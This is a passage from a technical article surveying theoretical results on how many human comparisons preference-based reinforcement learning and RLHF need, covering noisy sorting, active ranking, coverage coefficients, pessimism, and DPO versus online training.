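In an environment without chance, the learner needs only the best trajectory. A knockout tournament finds it in N − 1 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one trajectory. No method can guarantee the right answer with fewer, because every trajectory except the best has to lose at least once. This is about 95 per cent fewer comparisons than a complete ranking needs, but it is still more than a million comparisons and 1,450 hours. Christiano and colleagues needed far fewer comparisons for each of their tasks.

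### What mistakes add

*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) considers a judge who gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability p, independently each time. A simple remedy is to repeat every question and take the majority answer. The number of repeats must grow with log N to keep all the answers right, so the total number of comparisons grows as N(log N)². In 1994 Uriel Feige and three colleagues found a method whose total grows only as N log N. It inserts the items into a sorted list one at a time, using a search that tolerates errors.

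Gu and Xu proved that the smallest possible number of comparisons is, for large N, about

[1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) · log₂((1 − p)/p))] · N log₂ N

Here I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the number of bits of information in one noisy answer. The first term in the brackets roughly accounts for the comparisons needed to find where each item belongs, and the second for those needed to make sure that neighbouring items are in the right order. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the sum in the brackets is 2.28, so sorting the 1,048,576 trajectories takes about 48 million comparisons. With 30 per cent, the sum is about 10.5 and the total is 220 million.

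Real judges may be harder to work with than this, because repeating a question doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time. Gu and Xu cite a proof that no method can reliably recover the exact order if the learner can ask about each pair only once.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge also makes more errors when two trajectories have closer scores. If a million scores are spread evenly over a range of 20, neighbours differ by about 0.00002, and the judge picks the better one about 50.0005 per cent of the time. Ordering one pair of neighbours correctly with reasonable confidence would take tens of billions of answers.

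A ranking this fine is unnecessary. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, accept any ranking that misorders only items whose strengths differ by less than a tolerance ε. The number of comparisons then grows as (N/ε²) · log(N/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of failure, which is still more than one comparison per trajectory.

### Why structure removes most of the questions

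These counts treat trajectories as unrelated items, but a judge's opinion of one trajectory is usually evidence about others. In an extreme case, the 20-step environment has only one state and the reward depends only on the action, x or y. A trajectory with k x's then has a return of k·r(x) + (20 − k)·r(y), so trajectories with more x's rank higher if r(x) is larger than r(y) and lower if it is smaller. If the two rewards differ, one noiseless comparison between 20 x's and 20 y's reveals the order of all 1,048,576 trajectories.

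The saving depends on the assumption being true. A judge who wants the agent to repeat itself violates the assumption, so a learner that relied on it would infer the wrong ranking from that judge's answer.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study a more general structure. They describe each item by d numbers, which make it a point in d-dimensional space. The judge's taste is another point in the same space, and the judge prefers items closer to it. The learner knows the items' positions but not the judge's. They note that this model also covers judges who score items by a weighted sum of d features.

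The judge prefers whichever of two items is closer to the judge's point. The locations equally far from both items form a hyperplane, which is a line if d is 2 and a plane if d is 3. The learner finds out from the judge's answer which side of the hyperplane the judge's point is on. The hyperplanes for all the pairs cut the space into cells, and any two judges in the same cell have the same ranking.

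The number of possible rankings is therefore the number of cells, which grows only as N²ᵈ/(2ᵈ·d!). Ten items can stand in 3,628,800 orders, but if they are points in a plane, Jamieson and Nowak's counting formula gives only 916. With ten features and 1,048,576 trajectories, the minimum number of comparisons falls from 19.5 million to about 370, or about half an hour's work at five seconds each. A trillion trajectories would need only about twice as many comparisons.

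The learner has to choose its questions well to get near this minimum. In Jamieson and Nowak's method, the learner adds the items in random order and asks about a pair only if the pair's hyperplane passes through the region where the judge's point could still be. Otherwise, the earlier answers already determine how the pair is ranked. The region shrinks so quickly that when the k-th item is added, a hyperplane involving it cuts the region with a probability of order 1/k². There are k − 1 such hyperplanes, so the expected number of new questions is of order 1/k, and the total over all N items grows as log N. Averaged over all possible rankings, the method needs at most a constant multiple of d log N comparisons.

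In the worst case, the learner needs many more comparisons, because with two or more features a cell can have N − 1 sides and the learner may have to check every one. Random questions are also inefficient for finding the exact ranking, because they have to cover every side of the right cell by chance. With ten features, a random half of all the pairs would determine the exact ranking less than once in a thousand attempts.

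A learner can usually make do with approximate scores, and random comparisons are much better at providing those. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and fit the weights to n stored comparisons by maximum likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

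√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound, and the number of possible trajectories doesn't appear in it. But it limits the error only in the ways the compared items differed, so it gives no guarantee about behaviour unlike anything in the dataset.

A fitted reward model contains a complete ranking because it can score any trajectory. The judge supplies only a tiny part of that ranking, and the rest follows from the model's structure. The strong reading is therefore false whenever a model with few adjustable features describes the judge's preferences well.

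### Asking only when the candidates disagree

Jamieson and Nowak start with a list of items, whereas a reinforcement learning agent discovers trajectories as it acts. Wang and colleagues designed a procedure for this case, which they call the Preference-to-Reward interface. It sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which expects numerical rewards, and a judge who only answers comparisons. It works as follows:

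1. The interface starts with a confidence set containing every reward function the designers consider possible. It also runs a random policy once and keeps the result as a reference trajectory, τ₀.
2. When the learning algorithm produces a trajectory τ and needs its reward, the interface checks how far each function in the set places τ above or below τ₀.
3. If all the functions agree to within a small tolerance, the interface returns the figure from any one of them, and the judge does nothing.
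4. If they disagree, the judge compares τ with τ₀ many times. The interface uses the Bradley-Terry formula, or another known curve, to convert the share of wins into a difference in reward.
5. The interface returns this difference as the reward. It then removes every function whose predictions differ too much from the differences measured so far.

Measuring every reward relative to τ₀ shifts all the scores by the same amount, so it does not change how the trajectories compare. For algorithms that need a reward at every step, the judge can compare single state-action pairs instead of trajectories.

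Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Wang and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons is at most

D² / (α² · g²)

D is the eluder dimension of the set of reward functions. It is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, two candidate functions nearly agree on all the earlier ones but disagree on that one. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, D is roughly d. g is the largest reward error the learning algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that links differences in reward to the judge's answers.

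The bound contains D² because the candidates can disagree at most about D times, and each disagreement takes a number of repeated questions proportional to D/(α²g²). The bound doesn't include the number of runs in the environment because each round of questions rules out candidates, and once the remaining ones agree closely enough, the interface can label any number of further runs without asking the judge. The learning algorithm needs no more runs than it would with a true reward signal.

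The number of questions can still be large. In an environment with S states, A actions and H steps, Wang and colleagues give bounds of H³SA/ε² runs and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) questions, where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. The bound on questions is the larger one whenever SA is greater than α²H. If the scores had no structure, so that each of N trajectories could have any score, D would be about N and the interface would have no advantage over sorting.

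Wang and colleagues compare the interface with two simpler approaches. In the first, a judge labels every run the algorithm produces. This needs no extra runs, but the judge's work grows with the length of training, and training has to stop for an answer each time. In the second, developers learn the whole reward function before training begins, as OpenAI did for its language model InstructGPT. This works if they already have a good dataset. Otherwise they have to find trajectories that cover all the relevant behaviour, which can be at least as hard as the original reinforcement learning problem. The interface avoids this search because the learning algorithm explores the environment anyway.

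Wang and colleagues also modified a learning algorithm to use comparisons directly, which reduced the dependence on D from cubic to linear. But this version needs a comparison in every round, so its query complexity also depends on how hard the environment is to learn. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the delays from waiting for answers by updating the policy only occasionally. People can then answer a batch of questions in parallel, and the method selects the pairs in each batch by how informative comparing them would be.

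The interface is theoretical, and two parts of it would be difficult to reproduce in practice. First, nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a set of answers, although developers can instead measure how much several trained reward models disagree, as Shin and colleagues did to choose questions. Second, the interface assumes that repeated questions get independent answers. A person who sees the same two clips 100 times will probably remember their first answer, so developers would need many different raters, and the answers would then also reflect disagreements between them.

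### The cost of one-sided comparisons

The slope α strongly affects the bound. At a score difference of Δ, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), and the reciprocal of that slope is 2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ).

| Difference in score | How often the better trajectory wins | Inverse of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 |

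*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) uses this expression to show that the inverse slope can grow exponentially with the size of the features and weights. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) says the inverse slope can exceed 22,028, its value at a difference of 10. In the 20-step environment with rewards between 0 and 1, two returns can differ by up to 20. The factor 1/α² in Wang and colleagues' bound is then about 2 × 10¹⁷, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

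A judge who almost always gives the same answer reveals very little. Suppose two trajectories lead the reference by 5 and 6. The judge prefers them to the reference 99.3 and 99.8 per cent of the time, and telling these rates apart would take roughly 2,000 questions about each trajectory. If the judge instead compares the two trajectories directly, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time, and about 20 questions are enough to identify it. A fixed reference from a random policy, such as τ₀, is therefore a poor choice once the agent is competent.

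Li and Yan (2025) showed in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some methods really can take this long, so the bad upper bound isn't just the result of a loose proof. In one example, a language model can give three responses, with scores of 0, R and R − 2. One response in each comparison comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed policy that almost always gives the worst response. Both good responses nearly always win, so the learner can't tell which is better. With probability at least 1/64, it stays measurably short of the best policy for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with R.

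Taking both responses from the current policy doesn't always solve the problem. Li and Yan give another example with one good response and two equally bad ones. The learner's estimates of how the bad responses compare with the good one are uncertain, and its exploration rule favours responses with uncertain estimates. The learner therefore keeps producing the two bad responses and comparing them with each other, which gives no information about the good one. This too can last exponentially long.

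*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method to avoid the exponential factor. The method trains in stages. In each stage, the judge compares responses from the policy in training with those from a fixed opponent, and the trained policy becomes the opponent for the next stage. Even a weak opponent is useful for one stage, because if the best response beats it almost every time, a policy that learns to win nearly as often must be better than the opponent by at least some constant amount. After about R stages, where R is the range of the rewards, the opponent is good enough for its comparisons to be informative.

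Chen and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons grows as R⁷/ε², multiplied by terms for the number of features and the number of candidate reward functions. This is an important theoretical improvement, but ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than exp(R) only for ranges above about 22. For a range of 20, R⁷ is about 1.3 billion and exp(R) is about 490 million.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of the opponent on a language model with eight billion parameters, using a reward model as the judge. After three rounds, the policy beat the original model 91.2 per cent of the time when both responses in each pair came from the latest policy, and 89.4 per cent when one came from the original model. The difference is small, as one would expect when both win rates are already so high. They report a larger difference in average reward.

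Li and Yan propose comparing each new policy with the one just before it. They bound the regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy added up over all rounds. When there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the bound grows as the square root of the number of rounds and only polynomially with R. They proved this for a single prompt with a finite list of A responses, and the bound also grows as A². This makes it too large to be useful for the 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 word pieces.

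*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* removes the inverse slope by gradually restricting the questions to closely matched options. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, extend a similar idea to very general sets of reward functions. In each round, their learner picks the action that its current reward model scores highest. It then picks an opponent that has a high estimated reward and whose reward gap from the first action is still uncertain. When both actions are nearly optimal, their scores are close, so the judge's answers are informative.

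For rewards between −B and B that are weighted sums of d features, Zhang and colleagues prove that the regret after T rounds is at most about

d·√(BT) + d²B² / σ′(2B)²

where σ′(2B) is the slope at the largest possible difference. The exponential factor now appears only in the second term, which grows no faster than a power of log T. Over a long enough run, the first term dominates. But for B = 10 and a single feature, the first term overtakes the second only after more than 10³⁷ rounds. The algorithm might do much better than this in practice, since the bound describes the worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Each round also requires an exact search over all the actions and plausible reward functions, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be slow.

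These results use different measures of success. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that avoids the exponential factor by minimising preference regret, the shortfall in how often the policy wins. A policy can win often against a weak opponent and still fall far short of the highest reward. Chen and colleagues use preference regret within each stage, but their final guarantee is about reward.

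### Ranking more than two at a time

Raters can also rank several trajectories at once. A ranking of six responses contains 15 pairs, but the five comparisons between neighbours imply the other ten, so the saving over asking 15 separate questions is smaller than it seems.

Theoretical work usually describes such rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to K items. The judge first picks one item as the best, choosing each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and then repeats this with the remaining items until all are ranked. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the judge picks the top item first 67 per cent of the time and then puts the other two in the right order 73 per cent of the time, so the full ranking is correct about 49 per cent of the time.

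OpenAI split the rankings for InstructGPT into pairs and treated them as ordinary comparisons. Zhu and colleagues proved that this gives accurate weights with enough data, but that fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings uses the same data more efficiently. Their error bound for n rankings has the same form as their bound for n single comparisons, so it doesn't show that longer rankings help. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, criticise earlier guarantees because they don't improve with longer rankings and sometimes get worse.

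Saha and Gopalan show that how much larger groups reduce the number of rounds depends on what the judge reports. If the judge names only the winner among k items, the learner needs about as many rounds as it would with pairs. Each item appears more often in larger groups, but an item of average strength wins only about one in k of the rounds it appears in. If the judge ranks the top m items, the number of rounds falls by a factor of m.

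A round is a poor measure of human effort, though. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings carry more information but also place a greater burden on annotators. If the time a judge takes grows in proportion to the number of places they fill, the m-fold saving disappears.

Wang and colleagues prove a saving of up to a factor of K for their interface, but the proof relies on an odd feature of the Plackett-Luce model, which treats comparisons between copies of the same two items as independent. Instead of asking the judge to compare τ with τ₀ five times, the interface can present one list with five copies of each. If τ should win 71 per cent of the time, the model predicts that all five pairs will have the same result only about 18 per cent of the time. A person would notice the duplicates and put all the copies of the better item at the top, so the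 five answers would contain no more information than one. Wang and colleagues say that the saving might be an artefact of the model.

Saha and Gopalan's results depend on a related property, that the relative chance of choosing one item over another doesn't change when other items join the list. Near-duplicates can break this rule. Suppose a judge is equally likely to choose a fast run of the tea robot or a careful one. If a second, almost identical fast run is added, the choice model predicts that the judge will choose a fast run two times out of three. A person who first decides between speed and care would still choose a fast run only half the time. Responses sampled from the same language model often resemble one another, so their rankings may contain less independent information than the choice model assumes.

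## Coverage: what is proved about fixed and freshly collected comparisons

Suppose a policy produces the best possible trajectory once in every 1,000 runs, and people compare 500 pairs of its recorded runs. The probability that all 1,000 recordings miss the best trajectory is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If they do, the learner has no direct evidence about that trajectory, no matter how many people label the pairs or how carefully. It can only guess from similar trajectories, and the quality of that guess depends on the structure of its reward model. Proofs about stored comparisons therefore need an assumption about what the recordings contain, while proofs about fresh comparisons rely instead on a procedure for finding the missing behaviour.

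### Measuring coverage

Theorists measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a target policy does something and how often the data-collecting policy does it. For whole trajectories,

C(π) = max over τ of [P(π produces τ) / P(the data-collecting policy produces τ)]

A target policy that always produces the best trajectory in the example has a coefficient of 1,000. If the data-collecting policy never produces that trajectory, the coefficient is infinite.

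The strictest assumption bounds this coefficient for every policy at once. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as requiring the data to cover every distribution of states that any policy could produce. In the deterministic 20-step environment with two actions, each of the 1,048,576 trajectories has a policy that produces it. At least one of them makes up no more than 1/1,048,576 of any dataset, so the largest coefficient is at least 1,048,576.

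A weaker assumption bounds the coefficient for only one good policy, and that coefficient can be as low as 1. For data with numerical rewards, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 proof that covering one optimal policy is necessary and sufficient. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that collected the data.

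### Pessimism

A dataset that covers one good policy is enough only if the learner discounts high scores that rest on few comparisons. Suppose trajectories A, B and C have true scores of 1, 0 and −1, and the dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of C with B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C wins that comparison 27 per cent of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood gives C the highest score the model allows, and the learner chooses C, the worst trajectory. More comparisons of A with B would not reduce this risk.

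A pessimistic learner ranks each option by its lowest plausible score. A's lead over B is almost certainly at least 0.86 after 1,000 comparisons, but C's lead over B could plausibly be as low as −2.9 after one win. The learner therefore chooses A.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the difference can persist at any sample size. They construct a problem with four actions in which the maximum-likelihood choice falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the dataset holds. The pessimistic choice has a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n. Their general guarantee, for rewards based on d known features, is that the pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most a constant times

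Λ · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The square root bounds the error in the fitted weights, as before. Λ is a concentrability coefficient for features, and it is small if the compared items differed in the ways that matter for the best policy. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on Λ·√(d/n) by more than a constant factor. The result requires known features, the Bradley-Terry model and bounded scores. The constant contains the inverse slope that made the query bounds so large.

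### Why differences need coverage

Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the data need to cover differences too. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature cancels in every comparison, so the data never reveal its weight. A coefficient based on the features of the first action alone would be infinite. But the learner doesn't need that weight to choose between the actions, because the first feature is the same for both. When Zhu and colleagues subtract the second action's features as a reference, the coefficient is at most 1.

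Trajectories can be impossible to rank even if each one appears often in the data. Suppose a dataset consists of a million comparisons of A with B and a million of C with D. The learner can't tell whether A is better than C, because no chain of comparisons connects them. To rank trajectories that share no features, the learner needs comparisons that link all of them, directly or through others.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism to general reward models, including ones that score a trajectory only as a whole. Their method has four steps:

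1. Fit a reward model to the stored comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every candidate reward function that explains the answers almost as well.
3. For each policy, find the candidate under which its average lead over a reference distribution of trajectories is smallest.
4. Choose the policy for which this smallest lead is largest.

Their coefficient divides a candidate's error in predicting the target policy's average lead over the reference by its typical error on the stored pairs, and takes the largest such ratio. It is large if some candidate can fit the stored comparisons well and still be badly wrong about the target policy. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the target is, up to constants and minor logarithms,

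C² · κ² · log(M/δ) / ε²

Here κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the curve linking scores to answers, and M measures the number of distinguishable candidate reward functions. If the reference is one of the distributions that supplied the pairs, C² is at most the trajectory coefficient defined above. In the opening example, C² is at most 1,000 and can be far smaller if the reward model has useful structure.

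The coefficient is zero when the target is the reference itself, so this choice of reference also ensures that, with high probability, the learned policy is at least as good as the average recorded behaviour, even if coverage of better policies is poor.

The guarantee assumes that the candidates include the true reward function, that scores are bounded, and that the curve is known. The basic version also assumes a known model of how actions change the environment. A second version estimates this model from the recordings, which must then also cover the target policy's individual steps. The search in steps 3 and 4 is computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit on candidates with a penalty.

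### Covering steps or covering whole trajectories

Recordings can cover every step of a good policy without containing the trajectory it produces. If the data-collecting policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, the coverage coefficient is 2 for individual steps and 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, for whole trajectories. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that the step coefficient is always smaller, sometimes exponentially so. A guarantee that depended only on the step coefficient would therefore be much more useful.

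Zhan and colleagues prove that covering steps is not enough in general, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. For example, suppose an agent chooses x or y at each of two steps, and every recorded trajectory is either xy or yx. Each action appears in half the trajectories at each step, so the step coefficient is 2. Let a be the advantage of x over y at the first step, and b its advantage at the second. Comparing xy with yx reveals only a − b. If the answers split evenly, a equals b, but no number of these comparisons can show whether both are positive, which would make xx the best trajectory, or both are negative, which would make yy the best.

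The problem disappears if the data-collecting policy makes a fresh random choice at each step. Some runs are then xx or yy, and comparing those two reveals a + b. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* assumes data of this kind, with both trajectories in every pair drawn from one policy whose choices depend only on the current state. Zhan and colleagues' negative result allows the two trajectories to come from different distributions, which need not be produced by such a policy.

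Under the narrower assumption, the paper's preference theorem gives a guarantee that depends only on the step coefficient C_s. For H steps, the shortfall after n comparisons is at most about

H² · √(C_s / n)

multiplied by constants from the comparison model. The number of comparisons therefore grows as H⁴, whereas the trajectory coefficient for random behaviour grows as 2^H. For 100 steps, H⁴ is 100 million and 2^H is about 10³⁰.

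The method is again pessimistic. It fits a reward for each step and a value function that estimates future reward, and the theorem requires the chosen function families to represent both well. Because the paper treats the comparison model as fixed, the H⁴ rate also leaves out the inverse slope, which can grow exponentially with the range of possible returns.

The same paper proves that the problem is intractable for some goals that aren't sums of rewards. Suppose a run is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the learner sees only whether each recorded run succeeded. Even with two actions, a deterministic environment and a step coefficient of at most 2, any offline learner may need a number of runs that grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, the theorem implies that bringing the average shortfall below one eighth can take more than 260,000 runs. Random behaviour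 almost never succeeds at every step, and a failed run doesn't show which step went wrong.

The theorem concerns success labels, but comparisons would not make the problem easier. If a judge's answer depends only on whether each run succeeded, the answer can't contain more information than the two labels, and it contains none when both runs fail.

### Fresh responses judged by an old reward model

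Language-model developers often use fresh responses without new human answers, as in standard RLHF. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can require less coverage than offline contrastive methods such as DPO. Both approaches start from the same comparisons, so any difference comes from how they use them.

DPO's weakness is that its objective depends only on stored responses. Suppose the starting model gives responses y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces y₃. If judges are indifferent between y₁ and y₂, the unchanged model fits their answers perfectly. A model that gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.05 each and y₃ the remaining 0.9 fits them equally well, because the ratio between y₁ and y₂ is the same and so the DPO objective is too.

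Song and colleagues prove a stronger version of this result. Even if the rewards implied by the DPO policy are almost exactly right for the stored responses, some probability can move to y₃, which makes the policy's KL divergence from the starting model infinite. Developers use this divergence to penalise drift. It is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one.

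They show that DPO's guarantee requires global coverage, which means that the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one must be bounded for every possible new policy. There are 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 word pieces, so the old policy must give at least one of them a probability of 10⁻⁹⁴ or less. If the model could learn any policy, including one that always gives that response, the bound would have to be at least 10⁹⁴.

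Standard RLHF needs only local coverage, meaning coverage of policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting model. The limit follows from a short argument. Let the learned rewards lie between −R and R, and let η be the strength of the penalty. The starting model has zero divergence and a reward of at least −R. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective, and its reward is at most R, so

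R − η · KL ≥ −R, and therefore KL ≤ 2R/η

With R = 1 and η = 0.1, the divergence is at most 20. Training can enforce this limit because it samples from the current policy and measures the divergence directly.

The separation has qualifications. A limit on average divergence still allows a policy to make a few rare responses exponentially more likely, so Song and colleagues have to assume that the local coefficient is reasonably small. RLHF would also fail in the example above if the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score. The negative result proves that a bad policy can fit the data, but it doesn't prove that training will find one.

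Shared features can also compensate for responses missing from the dataset. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, y₁, y₂ and y₃ have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the dataset compares only the first two. If y₂ wins, the weights move towards the second feature, which favours y₃ even more than y₂. If all three responses start with a probability of one third and the weights become (−1, 1), the probability of y₃ rises to 67 per cent and that of y₂ falls to 24 per cent, even though y₂ won. This helps to explain why DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both responses in a stored pair. Moving probability to a missing response in this way is desirable if the true reward follows the features and harmful otherwise.

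Song and colleagues used their analysis to design HyPO, which combines DPO on the stored comparisons with a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses, so it needs no new comparisons. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The experiment supports the idea that limiting divergence helps, though Tang and colleagues found that coverage alone did not explain the gap they measured between online and offline training.

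The KL penalty is a weak form of pessimism because it discourages unfamiliar responses without estimating how uncertain their scores are. Zhu and colleagues regard a similar penalty in InstructGPT as a practical substitute for their method. Song and colleagues conjecture that it is too weak for standard RLHF to succeed when the data cover only one good policy.

### Exploration in place of a coverage assumption

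A learner that can act and request new comparisons can improve on its initial coverage. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes coverage as something an offline learner gets from its dataset and an online learner builds through exploration.

Many exploration methods use optimism, the opposite of pessimism. The learner judges each option by its best plausible score, often by adding a bonus that grows with uncertainty. In the earlier example, C's single win makes a high score plausible, so an optimistic learner tries C again. Either C turns out to be good, or the new answers lower its score and the learner tries other options. Zhu and colleagues describe a related rule that ignores estimated quality and asks about the pair whose feature difference is least covered by past comparisons.

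New questions about old recordings can connect trajectories that nobody has compared, as in the case of A, B, C and D, but they can't add behaviour that the recordings lack.

Exploration also takes many rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* cites a 2024 method that reaches a shortfall of ε with batches of about d/ε² comparisons, but needs at least on the order of d rounds. With d = 1,000 features, developers would have to update the policy, generate responses and wait for answers roughly 1,000 times, recomputing the exploration policy after each round. The paper adds that many exploration methods optimise objectives too complicated to use in practice.

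Access to a judge also does not make a rare response easy to find. The paper cites proofs that any learner that starts by sampling from a given model may need about as many samples as the coverage coefficient, whether it works online or offline. If the best response appears once in 1,000 samples, an online learner also needs about 1,000 samples before it is likely to see that response. It gains its advantage over an offline learner after that, when it can produce similar responses more often.

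### How each round can improve the next

*Coverage Improvement* analyses this advantage without any exploration bonus. In each round, DPO fits a new policy to fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. The policies are adjustable versions of the starting model, with one weight for each of d features. Let r be the distance between the current weights and the target weights, and let C(r) be the worst coverage coefficient for a policy at that distance. The paper proves that, with high probability, the next distance satisfies

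r_next² ≤ k · C(r) / n

where n is the batch size and k contains the remaining constants and logarithms. A smaller distance gives better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and reduces the distance again.

For example, suppose C(r) = exp(2r), the paper's simplest upper bound, and the batch is large enough that k/n = 0.004. For a starting distance of 3, the bound gives the following results.

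| Round | Coverage coefficient at the start | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.07 |

If the learner instead collected all four batches from the starting model, the coefficient would stay at 403 and the same formula would give a distance of about 0.64.

The paper also proves a lower bound for offline methods, so the comparison doesn't rest on upper bounds alone. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, an offline learner may need C/ε² comparisons to reach a distance of ε, where C is the initial coverage coefficient. The on-policy learner needs the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε), where R is the initial distance. For R = 3, C = 403 and ε = 0.1, these come to about 40,000 and 1,400 comparisons. Poor initial coverage can increase both counts, but its effect grows much more slowly for the on-policy learner as ε shrinks.

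These figures are growth rates, not estimates of how many comparisons a developer would need. With only ten features and favourable settings, the constants in the theorem multiply the required batch size by about 280,000. The theorem also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a target policy that the features can represent, and a judge who answers new questions in every round. If that judge is another language model, the policy converges to that model's preferences.

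The analysis also suggests how large each batch should be. Early batches should be large because coverage is poor, and the last should be large to make the result precise. If coverage improves quickly enough, the batches in between can be much smaller. The total is then roughly the first batch plus the last, instead of a full-sized batch in every round.

### Designing the stored data

A fixed distribution of prompts and responses can also provide good coverage, without sampling from the current policy. The same paper constructs such a distribution using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses measurements to minimise the worst remaining uncertainty.

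Suppose a single prompt has three responses, described by a single feature with values of 0, ½ and 1. The design minimises the largest squared distance of any response from the average, divided by the variance of the sampled values. If the sampler chooses all three equally often, the variance is 1/6 and the result is 0.25/(1/6) = 1.5. If it chooses only the two extremes, equally often, the variance is 1/4 and the result is 1, the lowest possible. Comparing the extremes is therefore the most efficient way to learn the feature's weight, even though a good policy would rarely produce one of the two.

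A classical theorem guarantees that, with d features, the corresponding value for one prompt can be as low as d. The paper extends the design across prompts with a guarantee of d². In each round, half the data come from this fixed design and half from the current policy. Two rounds are then enough. The batch size grows as dR²/ε², and the bound has no coverage coefficient.

Developers can prepare the designed half before training begins, so in this setting, old data chosen to cover the relevant differences can be as useful as fresh data. But the method would be difficult to apply to a language model because it requires known features, a separate design for every prompt, and the ability to produce any response the design selects, including ones the model would almost never write.

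### Adding new questions to an old dataset

Developers often have a large stored dataset and can collect only a limited number of new comparisons. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The learner represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution over reward functions and the ways the environment might respond to actions. It updates this distribution on the stored comparisons before collecting new ones.

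For each new question, the learner draws two complete guesses from the distribution, works out the best policy for each, and runs both policies. A rater compares the two trajectories, and the learner updates the distribution again. If the two guesses lead to policies that behave differently, the rater's answer helps show which guess is closer to the truth. As the uncertainty shrinks, the two policies become more alike.

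In an environment with S states, A actions and H steps, Agnihotri and colleagues bound the final policy's expected shortfall after K new questions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

√(δ₂ · S²AH³ / K)

The stored comparisons affect the bound through δ₂. If there are N comparisons and the rater prefers the worse trajectory with probability at most γ, then δ₂ is close to exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4). With 100 stored comparisons and γ = 0.2, the bound is about 600 times smaller than with δ₂ = 1. With γ = 0.5, it is only about five times smaller. The bound therefore depends heavily on the quality of the stored answers, and the method needs an estimate of how reliable the rater was.

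The bound has no concentrability coefficient. Agnihotri and colleagues instead count how often each state and action appears in winning and losing runs, and they say that low counts weaken the guarantee. But the final formula depends on the stored data only through N and the rater's error rate. Taken literally, it implies an almost perfect policy after a million comparisons of the same two poor runs, which is impossible if those runs contain no information about the rest of the environment. The exponential improvement therefore can't hold for every stored dataset, and the theorem doesn't show how many new questions are needed to fill a particular gap in coverage.

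## Experiments in simulated control tasks

Simulated robots and video games come with reward functions that researchers know and can hide from the agent. Researchers can use the hidden reward both to script a labeler that answers comparisons and to score the finished policy. They can therefore measure how closely an agent trained on a given number of answers matches one trained on the true reward, and how human answers compare with scripted ones.

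The design has a built-in limit: a scripted labeler's answers always fit a ranking, and people's may not.

### Comparisons gathered while the agent learns

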